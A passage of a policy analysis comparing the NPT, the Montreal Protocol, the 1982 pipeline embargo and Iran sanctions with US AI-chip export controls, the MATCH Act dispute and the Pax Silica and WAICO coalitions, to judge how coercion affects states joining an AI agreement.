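India had refused from the start to join the NPT, calling it discriminatory. The 1978 Act threatened the fuel supply for its power station at Tarapur, which American companies had built and which ran on American uranium under a 1963 agreement. India would not accept safeguards on all its facilities, and argued that withholding the fuel would break the agreement.

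The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused an export licence for a 38-ton shipment to India, but President Carter authorised it. In September 1980 the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipment. The Senate allowed it by 48 to 46, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. Supporters of the shipment had argued that its opponents were really punishing India for its ties to the Soviet Union.

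American exports to India then stopped, but Tarapur kept running. According to Kerr (2011), *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, France provided fuel until it adopted the same safeguards requirement in 1995, and China and then Russia supplied it afterward. India tested more weapons in 1998. Ten years later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States had created in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from some of its export rules at Washington's request.

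The pressure on India failed, but it did not cause India's refusal to join the treaty. According to *U.S.-India safeguards dispute*, an article from the Carter years, India had held since the mid-1950s that the big powers must disarm if small ones were to give up the bomb. India objected that the treaty allowed some states to have nuclear weapons and not others, and a gentler American fuel policy would not have changed that.

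### What the resentment cost

Countries kept joining the NPT while anger at the 1978 Act was at its height. GAO counted 12 countries ratifying the treaty in the Act's first three years, including Egypt, Indonesia and Turkey, which brought the number of members without nuclear weapons to 112. GAO could not tell whether the Act had helped. But if American pressure had provoked a general revolt, ratifications should have slowed, and there is no obvious sign that they did.

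But the Act also angered many countries that did not want a bomb. Foreign governments complained that it infringed their sovereignty, imposed conditions retroactively and weakened the NPT by adding to its requirements. Brazilians thought American policy reinforced the dominance of the North over the South. Japan considered parts of the Act onerous and counterproductive. Even Australia, whose own export rules were stricter than the American ones, found the policy too unilateral. Australians agreed with the aim but wanted Washington to rely more on the IAEA.

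Many buyers looked for other suppliers. The American share of reactor exports to non-communist countries fell from 86 percent in the early 1970s to 45 percent in 1974–77 and 39 percent in 1978–80. The Act came too late to explain most of that fall. Washington had already shaken buyers' confidence by refusing new enrichment orders in 1974, and the Arab oil embargo had made governments wary of depending on any single source of energy. But European officials said in 1980 that they had less confidence in American supply than before the Act. By then several European countries were building their own enrichment plants. GAO expected that by the mid-1980s foreign plants could supply all the US government's foreign enrichment customers, and it warned that the United States would lose influence over other countries' safeguards if it lost sales.

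Countries also kept complaining of unfairness after the Act's early years. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil only in 1998, after the two had set aside their nuclear rivalry and agreed to inspect each other's facilities. Even then, Brazil refused in its 2008 defence strategy to accept stricter inspections until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. The complaint helped keep India out of the treaty for good and may have delayed a few other countries from joining. More often, it led members to resist anything beyond the treaty they had signed.

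High membership is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the countries that joined the NPT had no weapons programme to give up. For them, it was one of the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues warn about.

### Threats that worked without being carried out

The harder cases are states that might have wanted a bomb. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look useless against such states because they succeed as a threat, before Washington imposes them. A government that depends on American trade and protection expects to lose a lot, so it never starts a weapons programme. The governments that do start one are mostly isolated regimes with less to lose, so the sanctions Washington does impose mostly fail.

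Miller tested this on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. From then on, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start a weapons programme, though sanctions did not halt programmes already under way. According to Brown University's profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

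A country that depends on the United States is usually protected by it as well as exposed to its threats, and a country that hosts American troops has less need of a bomb. South Korea sought one when it feared the troops would leave. So the correlation probably reflects some reassurance as well as fear of sanctions. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, reviewers of Miller's later book largely accept that American sanctions limited proliferation from the mid-1970s. If that is right, the laws that offended Europe and Japan may have been part of the same policy that deterred other countries from building bombs.

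A buyer depends on a supplier only if nobody else will sell to it. Gheorghe compiled a record of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014 that lists the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons acquired them between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had organised the main sellers into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The tenth, North Korea, acquired them after the Cold War. One of the ten, South Africa, has given up its weapons.

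India took full advantage of the earlier period. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials left the Americans unsure whether India would make a deal with the Soviets, and later told them what Moscow was offering. Britain, worried about losing out to France, transferred the design of India's first research reactor on better terms than the French had proposed. By the time South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant 20 years later, the sellers had started to coordinate.

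The timing fits Gheorghe's theory that rival suppliers weaken leverage, but also other explanations. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and American sanctions became more credible in the same decade. With so few new nuclear states, comparing periods cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of supplier rivalry. The negotiating records from India and South Korea are stronger evidence because they show buyers and sellers reacting to one another's offers.

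France and West Germany at first opposed joining the Suppliers Group but gave in under US and Soviet pressure, then applied its guidelines through their own export policies. Their consent was partly coerced, like that of the imagined Dutch parliament acting on day 149 of the MATCH Act's deadline, yet Gheorghe treats the group as the most effective part of the whole system.

The Soviet Union's role was also important, because a country under pressure from both superpowers had few others to turn to for help. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the superpowers had to work together to force some states to comply, and that this was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. They support this with the history of the negotiations and a dataset of how the two superpowers responded when states failed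 to join or broke the rules.

This weakens the NPT as a precedent for enforcement by the US Commerce Department alone. The closest nuclear counterpart to such enforcement is the 1978 Act, which led to few new agreements and drove some buyers away. The system that Coe and Vaynman describe is closer to the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose for AI, with China in the Soviet Union's place. The NPT is also no test of whether coercion could bring in a superpower. China stayed out until 1992 and kept its weapons when it joined.

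### What the ozone treaty's trade ban did

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer and were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The treaty itself penalized non-members. *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required every member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members would later extend the ban to products containing them, such as refrigerators.

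Members also had reasons not to sell to outsiders. From 1993, developing countries that joined could not export the chemicals to non-members. Other members could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so each ton sold used up a ton of the seller's allowance. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), communist East Germany's law gazette, printed the same rules that applied to the United States.

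The treaty also required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. Like the foreign direct product rule, this ban would have restricted goods because of how they were made. The members decided in 1993 that it was not feasible.

States that did not join the ozone treaty could also escape its trade controls by showing, with data, that they were fully complying with it anyway, according to a notice from the Global Atmosphere Division of Britain's environment ministry. The controls therefore penalized states for failing to limit the chemicals rather than for staying out of the treaty.

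### China, India and the money

China and India rejected the ozone treaty's original terms, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply as long as they used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person. Both governments expected hundreds of millions of their citizens to buy refrigerators, and the substitutes for these chemicals were expensive and came mostly from Western companies. Rich countries had also caused most of the damage. If China and India had stayed out and expanded production, they could have cancelled out much of what the members achieved.

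In London in June 1990, the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that ran the fund, and its decisions needed a majority among rich members and a majority among developing ones. The revised treaty acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The Protocol eventually became the first UN treaty that every member state had ratified.

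The order of events suggests that the threat of a trade ban was not enough to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, since the treaty had contained that threat from 1987 and they joined only after they were offered money. But the ban on importing the chemicals took effect only in January 1990, and the ban on products came later. China and India never faced the full penalty without also having the fund as an alternative. They also made CFCs themselves and had huge home markets, so they had less to lose than a small country that depended on exporting refrigerators.

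The money might not have been enough by itself either. A fund that covers only the extra costs of switching leaves a government about as well off as before, so it has little reason to join. The prospect of losing export markets gave governments a reason. In the joining condition, the fund lowered g, the gain from remaining unrestrained, while the trade ban raised the expected loss from staying out. The ban also protected members from being undercut, because a company could not move its CFC factory to a non-member and sell back to its old customers.

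No large country faced the ozone treaty's trade ban for long without the funding, or received the funding without the ban, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to countries joining. The evidence does count against the idea that an open threat necessarily keeps states out of an agreement. India had called the NPT discriminatory for two decades, yet it joined the ozone treaty, which included a trade penalty, once the terms had changed.

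### Why both treaties could combine pressure with consent

In both cases, the pressure came with a benefit and supported a treaty that many governments had helped to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT, but other states won changes on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. China and India had enough bargaining power to change the ozone treaty's terms before they joined. The United States met far more resistance, including from countries that shared its aim, when it added nuclear conditions on its own in 1978.

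An AI agreement could copy those features, but chips are different from uranium and refrigerants in ways that would make the bargain harder.

| | Enriched uranium | CFCs | AI chips under a strict agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What members give up | Nuclear weapons | One group of chemicals | The most powerful new AI models |
| What members still get | Nuclear electricity | Refrigerators that use other chemicals | Chips for permitted uses |
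| Limits on the leading powers | Five states keep their weapons | Rich countries cut first | Depends on the agreement |
| When a cut-off hurts | At the next refuelling, often within two years | When stocks run out | As existing chips wear out or fall behind |

A country could generate nuclear power while inspectors checked that it was not making a bomb, because reactor fuel needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. AI chips can go from a permitted use to a dangerous one without any such step, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing or limit how many a country could put together. The substitute for CFCs did the job consumers cared about, at a somewhat higher price. A banned AI model may have no substitute if a government wants the advantage that only the most capable model gives.

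That difference affects what a fund could achieve. In 1990 engineers could estimate the extra cost of switching chemicals factory by factory, and a few hundred million dollars was enough to start. A government that gave up advanced AI would want compensation for lost growth and military strength, and would have good reason to ask for a large sum. Cheap access to approved models and chips might satisfy a developing country that had no realistic prospect of leading in AI. It would appeal much less to China, which does have that prospect and could see any payment as compensation for staying second.

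## How allies, China and developing countries have responded to US chip controls

Governments' reactions to American chip controls since October 2022 are the closest available evidence of how they would treat an AI agreement enforced through chip supplies, since no state has yet had to decide whether to join one. Complaints about sovereignty are weak evidence that legitimacy affects those reactions, because governments can complain out of self-interest as well as principle. Stronger evidence would be a government rejecting a control from Washington but accepting a similar one by another route, or staying out of an American-led body it would benefit from joining.

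### The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has campaigned openly against the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend US export controls to allies' chipmaking tools if those allies do not adopt matching controls. In November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry told POLITICO that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, 2026). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. He then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

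Other Europeans have backed the Dutch. Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*, collects their statements for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, mostly from Reuters and Bloomberg. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, told his American counterpart that the EU had "serious concerns". He said that Europe shared the aim of preventing misuse of advanced technology and would cooperate more closely on an equal footing. President Emmanuel Macron of France, standing beside Jetten, called for solidarity with any member state under economic pressure, without naming the United States. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all the EU's instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". (One of those instruments is a 2023 law that lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion.)

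The Dutch also have a lot of money at stake. ASML made 29.1 percent of its 2025 sales in China, about €9.5 billion, and expects the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. The bill would restrict servicing as well as new machines, and ASML's service business brought in another €8.2 billion worldwide, only part of it from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. That is close to ASML's entire Chinese business, so it is best read as an upper limit. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also argues that blocking sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster.

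France has no company like ASML, so its support for the Netherlands is somewhat better evidence that the method of control matters. But Forissier also mentioned the consequences for European companies, and any EU government might back the Netherlands now hoping for the same help later.

### What the Dutch and Japanese accepted earlier

The Netherlands and Japan adopted the 2023 controls under their own laws after American pressure. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says both governments have taken significant steps to limit the supply and servicing of tools at advanced Chinese factories. They often did so discreetly, to avoid Chinese retaliation. A public American deadline makes quiet cooperation harder, because a Dutch government that met it would visibly be giving in.

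The Dutch accepted controls that they could call their own and are fighting controls that Washington would impose, which seems to fit the legitimacy argument. But the MATCH Act would also cost ASML more than the 2023 rules did. Those rules covered only some deep-ultraviolet machines, and two years later ASML was still making more than a quarter of its sales in China. The MATCH Act would cover more machines, as well as their servicing. A Dutch government that cared only about ASML's revenue could therefore have responded in the same way.

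The wider quarrel between Europe and the United States also affects the reaction. CSIS mentions steep American tariffs and repeated threats to invade a NATO ally, and concludes that politics in both the Netherlands and Japan now works against closer cooperation. Some of the anger at the MATCH Act is probably directed at Washington in general, so an American administration with better relations in Europe might meet less resistance to the same bill.

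In June 2026, two months after members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. So did the European Commission, Germany and Greece, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Dutch government evidently does not object to working under American leadership, although joining cost ASML nothing because Pax Silica is non-binding.

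The Dutch case therefore suggests only that imposing a rule strengthens an objection that would have arisen anyway for financial reasons. Washington could find out how much by negotiating over the same list of machines instead. CSIS doubts that BIS could manage such talks at present, because BIS has lost many experienced negotiators and cut back staff contact with foreign governments. CSIS also argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot restrict goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not already cover, but this seems too strong, since both did so in 2023.

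### The bill's progress in Congress

This opposition has not stopped the MATCH Act, though it may still slow it. Supporters want to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In July 2026 there was a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

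In early December the House and Senate had yet to agree on a final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the year-end package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, the Democrat who raised the possibility of a delay until 2027, considers the MATCH Act too broad and wants changes first. He still expects support for restricting China's access to remain strong. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December, IO+ reports.

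Writing in mid-November, Stanciuc links growing support for the bill to reports connecting Jensen Huang, who had by then stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. These reports had little to do with allies, and an AI agreement enforced through American law would be exposed to similar domestic events.

The bill has not become law, so nobody can yet tell whether it would do the damage its critics predict, such as Dutch customs officers enforcing an American order grudgingly. In public, Dutch ministers have argued for the right to make their own export decisions but have not threatened to drop the 2023 controls.

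### China's rules against foreign jurisdiction

China has complained about the controls, and on 7 April 2026 its State Council, or cabinet, also issued regulations against unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to People's Daily Online, they allow countermeasures against foreign measures that violate international law and the basic norms of international relations and also harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Chinese officials would presumably decide whether a measure met those conditions, much as American officials decide what national security requires.

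In the same month, China issued separate regulations on industrial and supply chain security. CSIS says these combine export controls, anti-sanctions rules and other existing tools into a single framework. It expects that a sweeping American law against Chinese chipmakers and their foreign suppliers would lead Beijing to use that framework sooner.

The timing suggests a link to the MATCH Act but does not show that the bill caused either measure. The first regulations came five days after the bill's introduction, and governments usually take longer than that to write such rules. China had also adopted rules against foreign extraterritorial measures and a law against foreign sanctions in 2021, before the first broad chip controls. American chip policy has probably added to China's existing effort to resist US jurisdiction over its trade.

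A company such as ASML could now face conflicting American and Chinese rules. If BIS ordered it to stop servicing a Chinese factory, China might penalise it for obeying and the United States might penalise it for disobeying. Suppliers would then have a reason to look for ways around the order, which could lower p, the chance in the joining condition that a state outside the agreement loses its chips. Dutch consent would remove part of the conflict. If the Netherlands refused the licence under its own law, China would have no American jurisdiction over the sale to counter, but it could still retaliate against ASML under its supply-chain rules.

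In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used its own legal powers to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, partly because of American pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. China's retaliation against a measure taken under Dutch law suggests that it objects at least as much to what a control does as to whose law authorises it.

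### Whether the controls stopped the United States and China from talking

Chinese officials have continued to discuss AI with the United States under the chip controls, which suggests that the controls have not made cooperation on AI politically impossible for China. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, about a year and a half after the first broad chip controls. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BIS announced its largest expansion of the controls about two weeks later.

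The agreement on nuclear weapons was easy in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither government wanted to let a machine decide whether to use them. It included no inspections or penalties. It shows that Chinese leaders would sign a statement about AI with a government that was restricting their chips, but not that they would accept limits on the models their companies train.

Contacts between the United States and China continued in 2026. CSIS described the White House as trying to preserve an economic détente with China ahead of a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi planned for May. Trump and Xi met in September while Congress argued over AI export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senate Democrats, including Andy Kim, a sponsor of the Senate's MATCH Act, held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with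 Xi. When Washington issued a new licensing rule in November, the Chinese foreign ministry complained that it broke "common understandings" between the two countries, so Beijing believed it had some understanding to protect. But the complaint concerned trade and technology, and no US–Chinese agreement to limit advanced AI was publicly known in early December.

So the chip controls did not block talks, but it is harder to say whether they helped bring any about. China might have negotiated partly to get the controls relaxed, as supporters of using them as leverage would expect. But the two governments were also dealing with tariffs and rare earths, and they held the 2024 AI talks even though the US was not offering to relax the chip rules. This record doesn't rule out that the controls make a deep agreement harder, since nobody has proposed one to China. It is, however, evidence against the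 stronger claim that Chinese leaders won't negotiate at all with a government that is coercing them.

### Two competing coalitions

Developing countries have had a more concrete choice, because the United States and China have both been recruiting members. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement.

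Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By June 2026 it also included India, the Philippines, Argentina and Costa Rica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. The AI Opportunity Statement, another American text, had 35.

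| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | The United States | China |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, with approval by members under way |
| Size | 7 countries at launch, 25 signatories by August 2026 | 29 signatories in July 2026, 38 founding members by November |
| Some developing-country members | India, the Philippines, Argentina, Kazakhstan | Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan |
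| Main offer to members | Joint investment in AI projects and supply chains | Practical cooperation and help building AI capacity |

Pax Silica has recruited members in the Global South without much difficulty, which suggests that American chip controls have not discredited American leadership there. India is a striking member because it spent decades calling the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and resisted American conditions on its reactor fuel. In November 2026 it signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration with nine other governments, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is partly meant to combat unauthorised transfers of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). India seems less troubled by a group of suppliers when it is invited to join. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's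 science ministry, called the same group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

Governments and their publics can disagree, though. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that while officials met in San Francisco, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The protesters were opposing a project on Philippine land, so the marches are poor evidence of what Filipinos think about chip controls. They do show that d, the disadvantage of appearing to accept American rule, can be substantial even in a country whose government has joined willingly.

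### Kazakhstan and the letter about choosing sides

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. In August it was the only country known to belong to both. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Kazakhstan also has a commercial motive. *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (Alimzhanov, 2026) calls membership a signal to investors, and the country has critical minerals that the coalition wants.

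American officials did not like the arrangement. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) disclosed a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the version of the story in The Jerusalem Post, the draft warned that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that its point was "you can't have it both ways".

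The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on leaked documents. As of early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the letter had gone out. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, a September report by the Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, says that Kazakhstan has reportedly come under pressure to decide. WAICO's growth from 29 signatories to 38 founding members doesn't show that the threat failed, because some of the new members may have joined before the leak.

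The draft would exclude Kazakhstan for belonging to a Chinese-led body, regardless of how it used its chips. If Washington applied the same approach to chip supplies under an AI agreement, a country could obey every safety rule and still lose access because of its ties to other countries. That would raise q, the risk to a compliant state, and make joining less attractive to the countries most determined to keep their options open.

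### Votes at the United Nations

China has also tried to win support at the UN for its complaints about export controls. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. It passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and most of its allies voted against it.

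China won the vote, but only about 40 percent of the UN's 193 members voted in favour, and a yes vote committed them to nothing. The vote took place ten months before the first broad chip controls, so it mostly reflected older complaints about supplier groups for nuclear and military goods. China has since brought the subject back to the Assembly, but any change in the totals would be hard to attribute to chips because the text covers all kinds of sensitive technology. The vote is mainly a sign that many governments were ready to see technology controls as unfair before Washington restricted AI chips.

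### Other explanations for who joined what

Some countries may have joined WAICO because of their financial ties to China. Pakistan and Laos both owe China large debts, which gives them good reason to attend a signing ceremony in Shanghai whatever they think of US chip controls. Money is a weaker explanation for Russia, which is itself a target of those controls and has a direct interest in building institutions outside US influence. China is also promoting its open-weight AI models, which users can download and run themselves, as an alternative to US technology.

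The United States also offers incentives. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. It has also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of either sum the department had spent. Jewish Insider had listed Panama in June among the countries about to join Pax Silica. The project there would check shipments against customs and company records, so it could help catch chip smugglers with the host government's agreement. If it works, it would be a small example of raising p by paying for cooperation instead of ordering it.

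Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and, a month later, WAICO. Hedging explains this better than any theory about legitimacy. Kazakhstan would not have joined Pax Silica if it thought American leadership illegitimate, or WAICO if it were simply following American pressure. But it is the only known member of both, so this kind of hedging does not seem to be common. Most governments may have chosen the bloc they already traded with, or may be waiting to see which offers more.

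The membership figures are all weak evidence of support, because countries give up little by joining. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and Xinhua's account of the WAICO agreement mentions aims such as beneficial, safe and fair AI but no limit on what members may build. Indonesia gave up no chips or AI models when it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Its signature gives little idea of whether it would join an agreement that required it to accept inspectors or lose its supply of advanced processors, which would be a much harder decision.

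## Whether pressure lasts when allies reject it: the 1982 pipeline dispute and the Iran sanctions

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, but it has not yet had to decide what to do if BIS orders ASML to do something that Dutch law does not require. European governments faced that problem over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 and over Iran in 2018. In 1982 they backed companies that defied the United States, and Washington lifted its controls within five months. In 2018 the EU forbade companies to comply with American sanctions, but most large companies left Iran anyway. Iran's government still refused to negotiate on American terms, and later enriched uranium to a higher level than before. Companies may therefore obey American rules that their own governments reject without the targeted state making any concessions.

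### The turbines for the Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 4,650-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Three European companies had orders for the turbines that would drive the compressors and keep the gas moving along the route. The American company General Electric was to supply the rotors, the turbines' spinning core. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), a secret forecast from that August, lists General Electric as the source of all 120 rotor sets.

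President Ronald Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union in December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying rotors, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make them to the same design and already had a Soviet order for 40. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies producing under American licences. He said the aim was to advance "reconciliation in Poland" (Reagan Library, 1982).

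The new rules covered foreign products made from American technical data, much as the foreign direct product rule does now. They also applied to existing contracts, so a company that obeyed might owe the Soviet Union damages (Cogswell, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*, 1984). In February, the State Department had opposed covering subsidiaries and licensees, partly because it was still trying to get allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982).

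Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver the equipment. West Germany said it could not stop its company from doing so, and Italy said companies would honour their contracts. The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* reported at the time that President François Mitterrand had decided to force the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to ship its compressors.

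In a legal protest, the European Community (1982) called the rules unlawful and argued, as Voetelink does today, that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that the United States had passed a law to stop American companies from joining other countries' boycotts. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, records a further complaint that Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain, the one export in which the United States dominated the Soviet market, while asking Europeans to give up sales of the equipment they made.

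Like the Dutch now, the Europeans had money at stake as well as a principle. They wanted the gas to rely less on Middle Eastern oil, and the equipment orders because unemployment in most of the countries involved was at or near its highest since the 1930s.

The United States penalised six companies in France, Britain, West Germany and Italy. It first barred companies that defied the ban from buying any American goods or technical data, then narrowed the penalty to items for oil and gas. A September 1982 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past helps explain the change. Two cabinet members favoured a lighter penalty for the British turbine maker John Brown, because the full penalty "could destroy the firm" and the British were good allies. The United States could have harmed these companies far more than it was willing to.

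### What the United States gained by lifting the controls

Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982 and announced an agreement with the allies. According to the Reagan Library's transcript of his radio address, they would tighten controls on strategic goods, monitor lending to the Soviet Union, and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. When a reporter suggested that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing", Reagan denied it, according to another transcript at the library.

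The reporter was close to the truth. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the promise on gas contracts was probably moot, since European demand for Siberian gas had already fallen. The French government later denied being a party to the agreement, although it took part in the studies. The day before the announcement, Reagan told the British prime minister that joint policies would affect Soviet behaviour more than the American measure had (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982).

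The Reagan administration also credited its firmness with making allies more cooperative in CoCom, the group through which Western governments coordinated controls on strategic exports. Many observers instead told the Office of Technology Assessment that allies accepted tighter controls because American officials brought concrete evidence that the Soviet military was using a particular technology, though the pipeline dispute may have made them more willing to listen. That experience suggests BIS might have more success with the Dutch by documenting how a Chinese factory used a machine than by setting a deadline.

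The embargo may have delayed the pipeline but did not stop it. The CIA expected the new line to begin deliveries in late 1985, about a year later than it would have without sanctions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Union begins gas deliveries to Europe* reports that Radio Moscow announced in January 1984 that the first gas had reached France. This is weak evidence that the new line was fully working, because the CIA had expected the first deliveries to use spare capacity in older pipelines. Oil & Gas Journal's *Gazprom's Yamal-Europe gas pipeline project nears start-up* dates the start-up to 1985 and calls the embargo "largely fruitless". Even if the line was a year late, the embargo may not have been the cause, because Soviet construction projects often ran late anyway.

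The embargo also gave Moscow reasons to work faster on the pipeline and on its own turbines. Time's *Incident at Urengoi* describes a project that had become a national crusade, with crews who could earn bonuses of up to six months' pay for fast work. The Soviet Union was already testing its own large turbines, and the European Community warned that the American rules gave it a strong incentive to speed up that work.

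The embargo would have hurt the Soviet Union more with allied support. The CIA judged that Moscow would face serious difficulty only if it had to rely mainly on its own equipment. Taking turbines from domestic pipelines could then have cut the gas supply inside the Soviet Union by as much as 30 billion cubic metres a year for a year or two, roughly what the new pipeline was meant to export. But the CIA thought that even then the Soviet Union would meet its commitments to Western Europe. Nobody knows what the six penalised companies would have done if the penalties had lasted several years, because Washington gave up before then.

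### Iran from 2010 to 2015, with Europe taking part

The pressure on Iran in the early 2010s had much wider support. The UN Security Council tightened sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in June 2010, with China and Russia voting in favour, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. The United States added secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for doing business with the target. Most international trade passes through dollars at some point, so Washington could threaten to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil.

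Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to about 1.1 million, and Iran could not bring home more than $120 billion it held in foreign banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018). Katzman (2013), in *Iran Sanctions*, attributes the fall in exports to the European embargo and to cuts by Iran's other customers. In 2012 the United States exempted 20 countries from its banking penalties because they had reduced their purchases, according to a separate Congressional Research Service note. So even this joint pressure relied partly on American threats against third countries.

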